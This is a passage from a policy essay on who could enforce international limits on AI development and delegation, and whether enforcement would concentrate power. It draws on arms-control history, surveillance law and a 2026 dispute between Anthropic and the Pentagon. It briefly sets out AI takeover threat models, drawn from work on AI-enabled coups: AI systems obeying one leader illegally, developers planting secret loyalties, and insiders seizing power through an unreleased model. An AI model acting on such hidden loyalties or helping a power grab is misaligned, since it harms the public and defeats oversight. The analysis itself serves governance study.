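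The United States is the obvious candidate for a single enforcer. mtslive's *America First* asks whether it could slow AI alone, on the premise that no other country can produce a frontier model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American rules and widening them later. It argues that these rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. But if Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the United States could not slow AI worldwide for long by itself.

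### Why members might fear the enforcer more than the violation

A dominant state can exempt itself from the rules it enforces. In August 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting its partners, abandoning a central rule of the monetary system it had led since the war. The American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It has a smaller exemption, which HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports is for companies with headquarters in the United States. The exemption has a rationale, since American officials can already supervise those companies, but a Malaysian cloud company still faces a licensing requirement that a nearby American competitor avoids.

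The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June raised the same worry, because one national administration decided who could use Anthropic's most capable model. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, points out that the government first restored the model to roughly a hundred American institutions, although the technology affects people everywhere.

American courts and Congress can restrain that administration, but people in other countries don't elect Congress. These checks are weak even within the United States. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended the restrictions on Anthropic and similar pressure on OpenAI within weeks. It cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes.

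An ally might reasonably decide that the enforcer is the greater danger. Suppose the agreement prevents 8 units of harm to the ally each year, but there is a 10% chance each year that the enforcer cuts off its access to AI, causing 100 units of harm. The expected harm from the enforcer is then 10 units a year, more than the agreement prevents. This gives the ally a reason to build its own chips and models, which would weaken the enforcer's control over everyone.

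The United States doesn't seem to want to be the enforcer. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes President Trump rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on press pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist". In both versions he said the United States would not allow such controls. In Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, the problem was also that a country able to lead was unwilling to.

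### The United States and China together

Two rivals can inspect each other more closely than an international body usually can. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms treaties and found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Only in two-party treaties did the parties promise not to interfere with each other's spy satellites and similar equipment.

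AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes something similar for AI, with American and Chinese auditors inside each other's laboratories. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so the auditors would have many records to check. Those records might reveal a forbidden training run, but they would reveal little about how Chinese ministries or American insurers use AI. Two governments that both want to automate their armies could also quietly agree not to inspect each other's military use of AI.

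An agreement between two states also has no judge to settle accusations of cheating. Resident inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty left in 2001. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. With only two members, the main penalty for cheating is to end the agreement, which also frees the cheater from its limits.

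The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, opposes any such deal because it expects China's ruling party to ensure that China breaks the rules while everyone else slows down. It compares this to German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control. The comparison is too sweeping, since the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles under the 1987 treaty while American inspectors watched. A better objection is that the leader in AI may not want a deal. *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, explains that warning a rival about training runs in advance makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

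Actual talks are at a much earlier stage. American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

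Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session that month.

The most relevant result is a limit on delegation. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The published Chinese account is vaguer, referring to keeping AI under human control. Neither government announced inspections or penalties, so the dialogue cannot enforce this limit or anything else.

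Some people think such a rule needs no enforcer. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a military that lets its systems escalate without permission endangers itself first, so it benefits from restraint whatever its rivals do. This is plausible for nuclear weapons but less convincing for drones, where an army may fear that waiting for human permission will lose the battle.

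### A club of willing states

A club of states can start without its most reluctant members and give outsiders a reason to join. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus modelled climate agreements and found that voluntary ones tended to collapse, but that small tariffs on non-members were enough to hold a large group together. An AI club could instead reserve access to chips for countries that accepted the limits.

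Multilateral bodies have a mixed record of punishing friendly states and their companies. During the Cold War, Western states jointly restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. When Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, CoCom had no power to impose a penalty. The United States, its strongest member, acted instead, and Congress banned the company's products for three years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test to restrict nuclear exports, exempted India in 2008 because the United States wanted to trade with it.

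The European Union is the best counterexample, because its members gave a court authority over themselves. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for ignoring an order about its judges, and the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. That authority took decades of shared law to build, and few governments would give it to a new multilateral body for AI.

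On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the partners are Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and five Asia-Pacific countries (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea). The declaration is meant to protect sensitive technology and supply chains, not to limit AI, and each government would have to act through its own laws. The group has an obvious gap as the core of an enforcement club, because neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, signed the declaration.

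### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for a universal enforcer, an International Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and enrichment plant in the world. Countries would have been allowed to do only harmless nuclear work, under licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that this would have made verification fairly simple, because a government would have broken the rules merely by possessing an enrichment plant.

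An earlier American report had deliberately avoided enforcement. Baruch added automatic punishment and insisted that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted decisions made by simple majority. Most UN members then sided with the United States, so the Soviet Union saw this as much like American control.

The two sides also disagreed about whether disarmament or the authority should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the authority could stop everyone else from building them, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs abolished before any authority existed. OSTI's *international control*, an American government history, notes that American officials considered no concessions on this order because they feared Soviet troops in Europe, where American forces were withdrawing quickly.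 A UN commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining. Soviet opposition then ended the plan in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

An AI agreement would face the same problem of who goes first. If the leading country kept its best models until everyone else had opened their laboratories to inspectors, the others would be accepting inspection in exchange for a promise that it would give those models up later. If it gave them up first, it would lose its lead before it knew whether inspection worked.

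### What the nuclear and chemical inspectors achieved

Governments settled for inspection without ownership when they created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities and other sites. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists inspecting facilities and verifying non-proliferation among its core powers. The treaty behind most of this work obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, so a universal body can favour powerful states too.

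In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked declared nuclear material in Iraq while Iraqi scientists ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same complex. The agency also missed Libya's programme, and an exile group, not an inspector, publicly exposed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to undeclared places, but countries can decline to sign it.

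Inspection worked in North Korea, but enforcement was slow. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples and found that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection the next year, and the agency reported it to the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are limited to withdrawing assistance and suspending a member's privileges. The council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. It also sanctioned Iran that year. The agency referred Syria to the council in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, but the council never acted because Russia and China objected.

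The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger formal powers. Its treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever demanded one. A government that does so may have to reveal what its spies know, and an inspection that finds nothing would help the suspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that countries do not use this right when a great power protects the violator.

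The OPCW has nonetheless achieved a great deal. With about 100 inspectors, it verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, every stockpile that members had declared. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN inquiry into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW's members got around the veto the next year by voting, by a large majority, to let the organisation name attackers itself. It blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a light penalty but more than the Security Council had imposed.

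Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI inspectorate whose inspections start automatically when monitoring of computing power shows an anomaly, so that no one has to make an accusation. This would remove the political obstacle but bring back the problem of false positives. If the trigger wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 data centres each month, a hundred inspectors in teams of five would have 200 false alarms to clear, or ten site visits per team every month. The inspectors would also be hard to hire, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers earn $500,000 or more. The shortage might matter less for everyday delegation, where a labour inspector could work out whether a courier manager reads the files.

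### Would it take a world government?

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that strong regulation to stop powerful AI from escaping human control would in effect require a world government.

1. The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, with a range of three to thirty.
2. The number of countries and firms able to make, buy or rent AI of a given power therefore rises quickly.
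3. To hold such AI to the same rules, regulators must keep adding countries, ordinary chips and eventually most software, since no clear line separates AI from other programs.
4. Some of those countries will refuse, so somebody must be able to force them.
5. Global regulators so far have mostly had the power to scold or nudge.

If the price of using AI falls tenfold each year, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen more slowly, by about threefold a year according to Scher and colleagues' estimate, so a regime that covers only training would have more time than Hanson suggests. But the price of use is what matters for limits on delegation, so Hanson's second step looks right.

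The usual reply is that narrow regimes have worked without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. National governments police their own factories, a shared fund helps poorer countries pay to comply, and members restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stay out. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

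Those chemicals had few makers, and substitutes were on the way. Anyone with the right instruments can also measure the gas in the air without asking permission, whereas an automated dismissal leaves no such trace. The reply therefore refutes the claim that only a world government can make countries comply, but it doesn't show that an AI agreement would be easy to enforce.

Hanson's fourth step is strongest for harms that a single breach can cause, such as the escape of a dangerous system. Limits on everyday delegation can survive some holdouts, as long as members don't lose so much business to them that they leave too. Tariffs might be enough to prevent that, and governments already know how to impose them.

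### Who could enforce anything now

Accascina points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. The United Nations' AI panel publishes scientific assessments but can't order anyone to do anything. Britain and the United States test advanced models, but only because the companies let them.

The voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies is slightly stronger than it sounds. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to run those controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that, because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks them, on the ground that it deceived the public. The commission couldn't stop a company from automating its decisions,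 because no company promised not to, and the accord doesn't bind foreign developers.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Their model is a proposal, so it has no power yet. Such audits would inform an enforcer, but somebody would still need the authority to act on a bad result.

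For now, the US Commerce Department is the authority with proven reach across borders. It can stop chip sales and has shown that it can take a model offline worldwide. The EU can fine foreign companies, but only for what they do in its market. Neither could make the other's government keep humans in charge of its ministries. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime, and an international monopoly on advanced AI much like Baruch's authority, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which is most feasible.

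## Judging whether enforcement would concentrate power

The US Commerce Department was able to take an AI model offline worldwide because it has legal powers that other governments lack. An enforcer of limits on AI delegation would need similar advantages, and it would probably know far more about ordinary people. Those advantages could themselves concentrate power.

### How an enforcer could gain power

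An enforcer that reads AI account logs learns what firms, journalists and political parties are planning, while they learn almost nothing about the enforcer. Suppose an opposition party uses an AI system to draft its campaign strategy. An official who can search the logs for unsanctioned automation can also search them for the party's name, and the party might never find out. Rival governments would likewise worry about what inspectors could learn in their data centres.

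When many people break a rule, officials can choose whom to prosecute. If each firm has a 10% chance of violating the limits in any year, independently of other years, 41% will have violated them at least once within five years. An official who wanted to punish 100 unfriendly newspapers could bring sound cases against about 41 of them and ignore thousands of similar violations elsewhere. Even if courts decided every case correctly, the prosecutions could help silence the press.

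A limit on everyone else's AI also makes the enforcer's own AI more valuable. The enforcer has a good excuse to exempt itself, because people can't read billions of messages. But if newspapers and courier companies have to keep people in charge while the police and the tax office automate, the state can act faster than anyone who might challenge it.

Once the enforcer has the logs, using them for another purpose costs little. In the earlier example, a small AI model read everyone's conversations for $62 million a year. Searching the same conversations for tax evasion would take a new instruction and perhaps another $62 million. Each new use might be reasonable by itself, so a legislature could approve ten of them without voting on whether it wanted general surveillance.

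The last mechanism is the loss of officials who might refuse an order. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready to stop them but let them pass. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders and, if the government harms the people they come from, can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. AI could weaken both restraints by replacing soldiers and police. It could also help a government predict protests and shut them down before they have any effect.

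*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them. A head of state could deploy AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty that later users don't detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and persuasion.

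An automated enforcer would be an attractive target for such a group. It would hold records from the whole economy and have the authority to close firms, and people would be used to obeying its decisions. Whoever controlled its AI could suspend a hostile broadcaster's accounts without persuading any inspectors.

### The argument that enforcement ends in tyranny

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general version of this argument in 2019 with his vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that will probably devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at controlling individuals and one another. His reasoning about the most dangerous kind of black ball is roughly as follows.

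1. Suppose a new technology lets almost anyone destroy a city. If even one person in a million wants to do so and doesn't fear punishment, deterrence will fail.
2. People can't reliably keep every such technology from being invented, or remove everyone's wish to use it.
3. States would therefore have to catch people while they were still preparing an attack, which could mean watching everybody all the time.
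4. Some states would refuse to watch their citizens closely enough, so somebody would have to compel them.

To illustrate the third step, Bostrom imagined a "freedom tag" that everyone has to wear around the neck. The tag constantly uploads video and sound, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check whatever the AI flags. He calculated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. Reading everyone's AI conversations would be far cheaper. The $62 million in the earlier example comes to about five cents per user.

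Bostrom did not recommend the device or take a position on whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh its dangers. He warned that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government committed to a bad ideology might never allow people to try anything else.

His argument also applies less directly to delegation than to weapons. When many people each do a little harm, he thought states could usually punish violators afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped. He made an exception for behaviour that is very hard to observe, and everyday delegation probably falls under it. Bostrom guessed that a saving of under 1% of income might tempt half the world's people into harmful behaviour of this kind, so voluntary restraint would probably fail.

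Matthew Barnett applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2023 online debate about pausing its development. His conclusion depends on the ban being long and the cost of training falling.

1. A pause would be likely to last, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe. Temporary bans can become permanent. Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011 led to a complete exit from nuclear power.
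2. Training would keep getting cheaper as chips improved and researchers found better methods.
3. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, so some would try.
4. A long ban would eventually have to cover ordinary computers, the exchange of research and unwilling countries. That would probably take a global police state.

Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough to justify a police state.

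His figures show why the length of the ban matters so much. He cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years and that, in computer vision, the amount of computing needed halves about every nine months. Taking 2.5 years for the price, a training run that costs $C_0$ today would after $t$ years cost

$$C_t = C_0 \times 2^{-(t/2.5 + t/0.75)}.$$

A $100 million run would then cost about $250,000 after five years and $600 after ten. If a research ban stopped the improvement in methods, the run would still cost about $6 million after ten years, so the ban would greatly delay the need to police home computers. *If Anyone Builds It*, which supports such a ban, concedes that AI won't need enormous computing power forever, because people could learn more efficient methods by studying existing models.

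Nora Belrose opposed a pause in the same debate, mainly because she expected it to weaken safety research and push AI projects underground or abroad. She also thought a global body strong enough to enforce a pause would make permanent tyranny more likely. But she referred readers to Barnett for that argument, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without assuming an indefinite ban. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and costs keep falling, so confining such AI to a few organisations would take "increasingly draconian measures". They think even success would be risky, because a flaw in one model could affect every product that relied on it, and only a few companies' researchers could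 study the model closely.

In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that the controls may spread beyond AI, because the next powerful digital technology would give governments the same reason to restrict what people build and publish. They challenge supporters of strong controls to say where they would stop, and whether they would accept, for example, government approval of every new model or limits on researchers' movement between countries.

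Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. These measures are good defences against criminals who misuse AI. They do less to prevent a gradual loss of human influence, because there is no attack to stop. However, Kapoor and Narayanan also want to protect the free press and fair labour markets.

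### Replies made for training bans

Supporters of limits on training reply that tracking specialised chips would affect very few people, because the chips are so expensive. The main proposals also don't include universal surveillance. This is a fair answer to the claim that a training ban starts with making people wear cameras.

The monitoring could still spread if training moved out of large data centres. Engineers might design a way to check chips without exposing their owners' data, but a government could choose a more intrusive method because it was cheaper or revealed more.

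In *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a review of the debate, Scott Alexander says he thinks it is silly to worry about a world dictatorship. In his view, global treaties fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. He expects voters to stop supporting a ban once it interferes with their laptops or gaming computers. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, likewise observed that no treaty had yet led to global tyranny.

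Alexander also expects any pause to be temporary. He estimated that even drastic limits on computing power could delay a singularity, a period of runaway technological progress, only from about 2040 to 2070. If he is right, governments would abandon the pause before it led to the police state Barnett describes.

A long ban might not need a police state. Alexander notes that California has come close to banning new housing through ordinary regulation, which people a century ago might have thought impossible without hypercompetent police. American companies ordered almost no nuclear plants after the 1970s, partly because regulation had made them expensive. These examples weaken Barnett's case, but houses and reactors are large and stay in one place. Once people could train dangerous models on home computers, home distilling under Prohibition would be a better comparison.

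### The same replies applied to everyday use

Most of these replies are weaker when applied to limits on delegation. Chip tracking would affect few people but reveal almost nothing about who makes a firm's decisions. An enforcer trying to police all delegation would have to deal with millions of firms and more than a billion users of AI services. Universal surveillance could develop without anyone wanting it. Officials might start with complaints and audits, find that these miss most violations, and then ask for account logs.

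A limit on delegation also has no natural end. Governments could lift a training ban once researchers had learned to make advanced AI safe. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose influence even if every AI system obeys its user. No technical discovery would therefore make the limit unnecessary, and better AI would probably strengthen the case for it.

Alexander's point about voters becomes stronger, at least for rules that people notice. A government that stopped households from using AI agents to book holidays or claim refunds would soon face angry voters. But if a provider quietly sends copies of its logs to an enforcer, users can carry on as before, and most won't feel burdened enough to vote against the monitoring.

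Barnett's argument also changes, because the long ban he had to predict would now be part of the plan, and the price of using AI is falling even faster than the cost of training it. But members could tolerate some holdouts, so they wouldn't need a world government. The more realistic danger is a national agency that collects a great deal of information and rarely has to explain how it uses it.

Applying the limits only to governments, armies and large employers would reduce that danger. In the United States, firms with at least 500 employees make up about 0.3% of the 6 million firms in the earlier examples. But they employ roughly half of private-sector workers, so many people's work would still be open to inspection, although their private accounts could be exempt.

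### Surveillance powers after they are granted

Critics often assume that an enforcer's powers will end up being used for other purposes, as McGirr argues happened after Prohibition. American surveillance law offers more recent evidence.

A delayed-notice search warrant lets officers search a home or office secretly and tell the owner later. Congress authorised such warrants nationwide in the Patriot Act, six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Federal court statistics for the 2013 fiscal year list 11,129 requests for these warrants or for extensions. Of these, 9,401 (84%) were in drug cases and 51 (0.5%) were in terrorism cases.

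Politicians had promoted the Patriot Act mainly as a defence against terrorism, but its warrant provision also covered other crimes, so investigators acted legally when they used the warrants against drug dealers. If an AI law let inspectors read account logs for "serious violations" of any kind, they too could use the power beyond the purpose for which the law was promoted, without anybody amending it.

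Foreign-intelligence surveillance shows how a power can spread to people it wasn't supposed to target. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. Agencies also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for them. The FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches, according to a court opinion that the government released in May 2023. They included searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

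Oversight then had some effect. The FBI tightened its rules, and its reported searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, though a change in the counting method explains part of the fall. The FBI kept the power to make these searches without a warrant. In April 2024 a proposal to require one for most of them failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

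Governments sometimes give up powers. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and proposed a way for the government to read any encrypted message. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with encryption code. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

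Software companies knew that the export rules were costing them sales, so they had a reason to fight them. Secret surveillance creates opponents less readily, because the people it affects may not know about it. American intelligence agencies had been collecting telephone records in bulk for more than a decade when Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

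These cases may make the risk look worse than it is, because scandals attract more attention than powers that end quietly. American rationing in the Second World War affected every household and was almost entirely over by 1947. But everyone noticed rationing and knew when the war had ended. If an enforcer read account logs to prevent a slow loss of human influence, the surveillance would be harder to notice and the threat would have no such clear end.

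### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government punished Anthropic, an AI company that had refused in its contract terms to let the government use a model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the technology for any lawful purpose and objected to a private supplier deciding what the military could do. That position doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance.

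After negotiations failed in February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that officials had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Military contractors were told to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The company's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million.

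On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled largely for Anthropic. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology worked and had given the company no chance to correct the mistake.

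A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change its Claude model to block work the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the decision depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for department work, but it did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

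Neither ruling settles how far the state may use AI to watch its citizens. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains of this in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. He blames Congress for leaving people's privacy to closed-door negotiations between the military and a few companies. He adds that the California court left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

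The dispute matters for an automated enforcer because its AI supplier might be one of the few parties able to refuse an improper order. Hundreds of inspectors could object if they read the logs themselves, but if a model reads them, the supplier may be the only party that can object, and the government can look for another supplier. A government that can punish or replace every supplier that objects has removed much of the protection against unlawful policies, though there is also a good case against letting an unelected company overrule a lawful one.

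### What happens without enforcement

Enforcement should be compared with a world where nobody enforces limits on AI, because power could become very concentrated there too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a single country, company or even person could end up with almost all global power. Leaders could take control of automated armies, or companies could use a temporary lead to shape regulation and claim patents on an enormous scale.

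A lead can grow even if the follower never slows down. Suppose AI lets a company double its output in four years, then again in two, then again in one, and a rival follows the same path two years behind. The leader's output is 1.4 times the rival's after four years and 2.8 times after seven. If output kept doubling every four years, the ratio would remain 1.4. Whether a small lead becomes permanent therefore depends partly on whether AI makes growth accelerate, which nobody yet knows.

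*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how insiders could take advantage of such a lead. In its hypothetical case, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system before anyone outside can use it. Without effective oversight, they begin using it to gain power, perhaps at an elected government's expense. Limits on everyday delegation wouldn't stop them, but an auditor with access to the company's internal logs might.

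Enforcement is worth its own dangers only if it removes more of this risk than it adds. Let $p$ be the chance that power becomes concentrated without an agreement, $e$ the share of that chance that enforcement removes, and $q$ the additional chance that the enforcer itself becomes the danger. Enforcement makes power concentration less likely overall if

$$ep > q.$$

If $p$ is 20% and enforcement removes a quarter of it, $q$ has to be below 5%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but the condition still shows that intrusive enforcement does more harm than good when it doesn't work, because $e$ is then close to zero while $q$ is not.

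The effect on power also depends on whom the limits bind. A rule that keeps human officers in command of the police and the army preserves people who could refuse to help with a coup, so enforcing it would help spread power. Reading the logs of households and small firms would do little to prevent a coup and would give the state a lot of information. A government that policed everyone else but exempted its own ministries and security services could easily leave power more concentrated than if it had done nothing.

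### Comparing the methods

Methods are generally easier to abandon when they leave no permanent archive and when other agencies don't come to rely on them. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the details of a law could change any of them.

| Enforcement method | People watched | Discretion given to the enforcer | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering and tracking AI chips | Few, mainly chip owners and cloud companies | Low | Fairly easy, though tracking tools may stay in place |
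| Searching for hidden computing sites | Few for large sites, many for small ones | Moderate, and high if officials can search ordinary premises | Fairly easy |
| Making firms declare AI systems | Few directly, though the records describe decisions about many people | Low if the duty covers every system of a given type | Fairly easy if the enforcer deletes the records |
| Auditing randomly chosen large employers | Managers and staff at the chosen firms | Low | Easy |
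| Rewarding whistleblowers | The people they report | Moderate, because officials choose which tips to pursue | Easy |
| Having AI providers keep logs and release them under warrant | Many whose logs the provider keeps, few whose logs anyone reads | Moderate | Moderate, because the archive may outlast the rule |
| Having an AI monitor read all account logs | Potentially more than a billion | Very high | Hard, because enforcement comes to depend on it |
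| Cutting off access through suppliers | Few, unless suppliers must identify every user | Very high if one official can give the order | Easy to restore access, harder to restore suppliers' independence |
| Requiring human command in ministries and armies | Officials and officers | Moderate, because someone must judge secret work | Very easy, which makes the safeguard fragile |
| Sabotaging or bombing a holdout's facilities | Mostly foreign officials and researchers | Very high | Impossible to undo the deaths and damage |

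## Limiting the enforcer's powers without losing credibility

An enforcer would be much less dangerous if it could learn only whether people comply. Most inspections reveal more, so even honest governments and firms have a reason to refuse them.

### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is finding a level of access that gives inspectors a good enough chance of catching a violation, without whatever else they see giving their own government too large a military advantage. Sometimes no such level exists.

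Their model has one state that might secretly arm and a rival that watches it. In simplified form, the first state complies if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, $\tau$ is the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt, $S$ is the reward that the state would lose if caught, $G$ is what it would gain by succeeding, and $k$ is the cost of trying. If $\lambda$ is 10%, $S$ is 10, $G$ is 60 and $k$ is 1, the rival has to detect at least 44% of failed attempts. Spies might detect only 20%, in which case the state would have to admit inspectors, who might also learn where to bomb it. The model assumes that an honest state is never falsely accused, so it probably makes an AI agreement look easier than it would be.

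Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspectors' work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to watch Germany. The most successful interwar limits covered only battleships and other capital ships, which spies could count without permission.

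States sometimes accept intrusive inspections. A 2026 book by Vaynman finds that political upheaval inside a rival can lead a state that had expected deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

In War on the Rocks, Daley calls for "filterability", a rule that the monitoring system itself must separate evidence of compliance from information inspectors don't need. Daley doesn't consider it enough for inspectors to promise to ignore that information.

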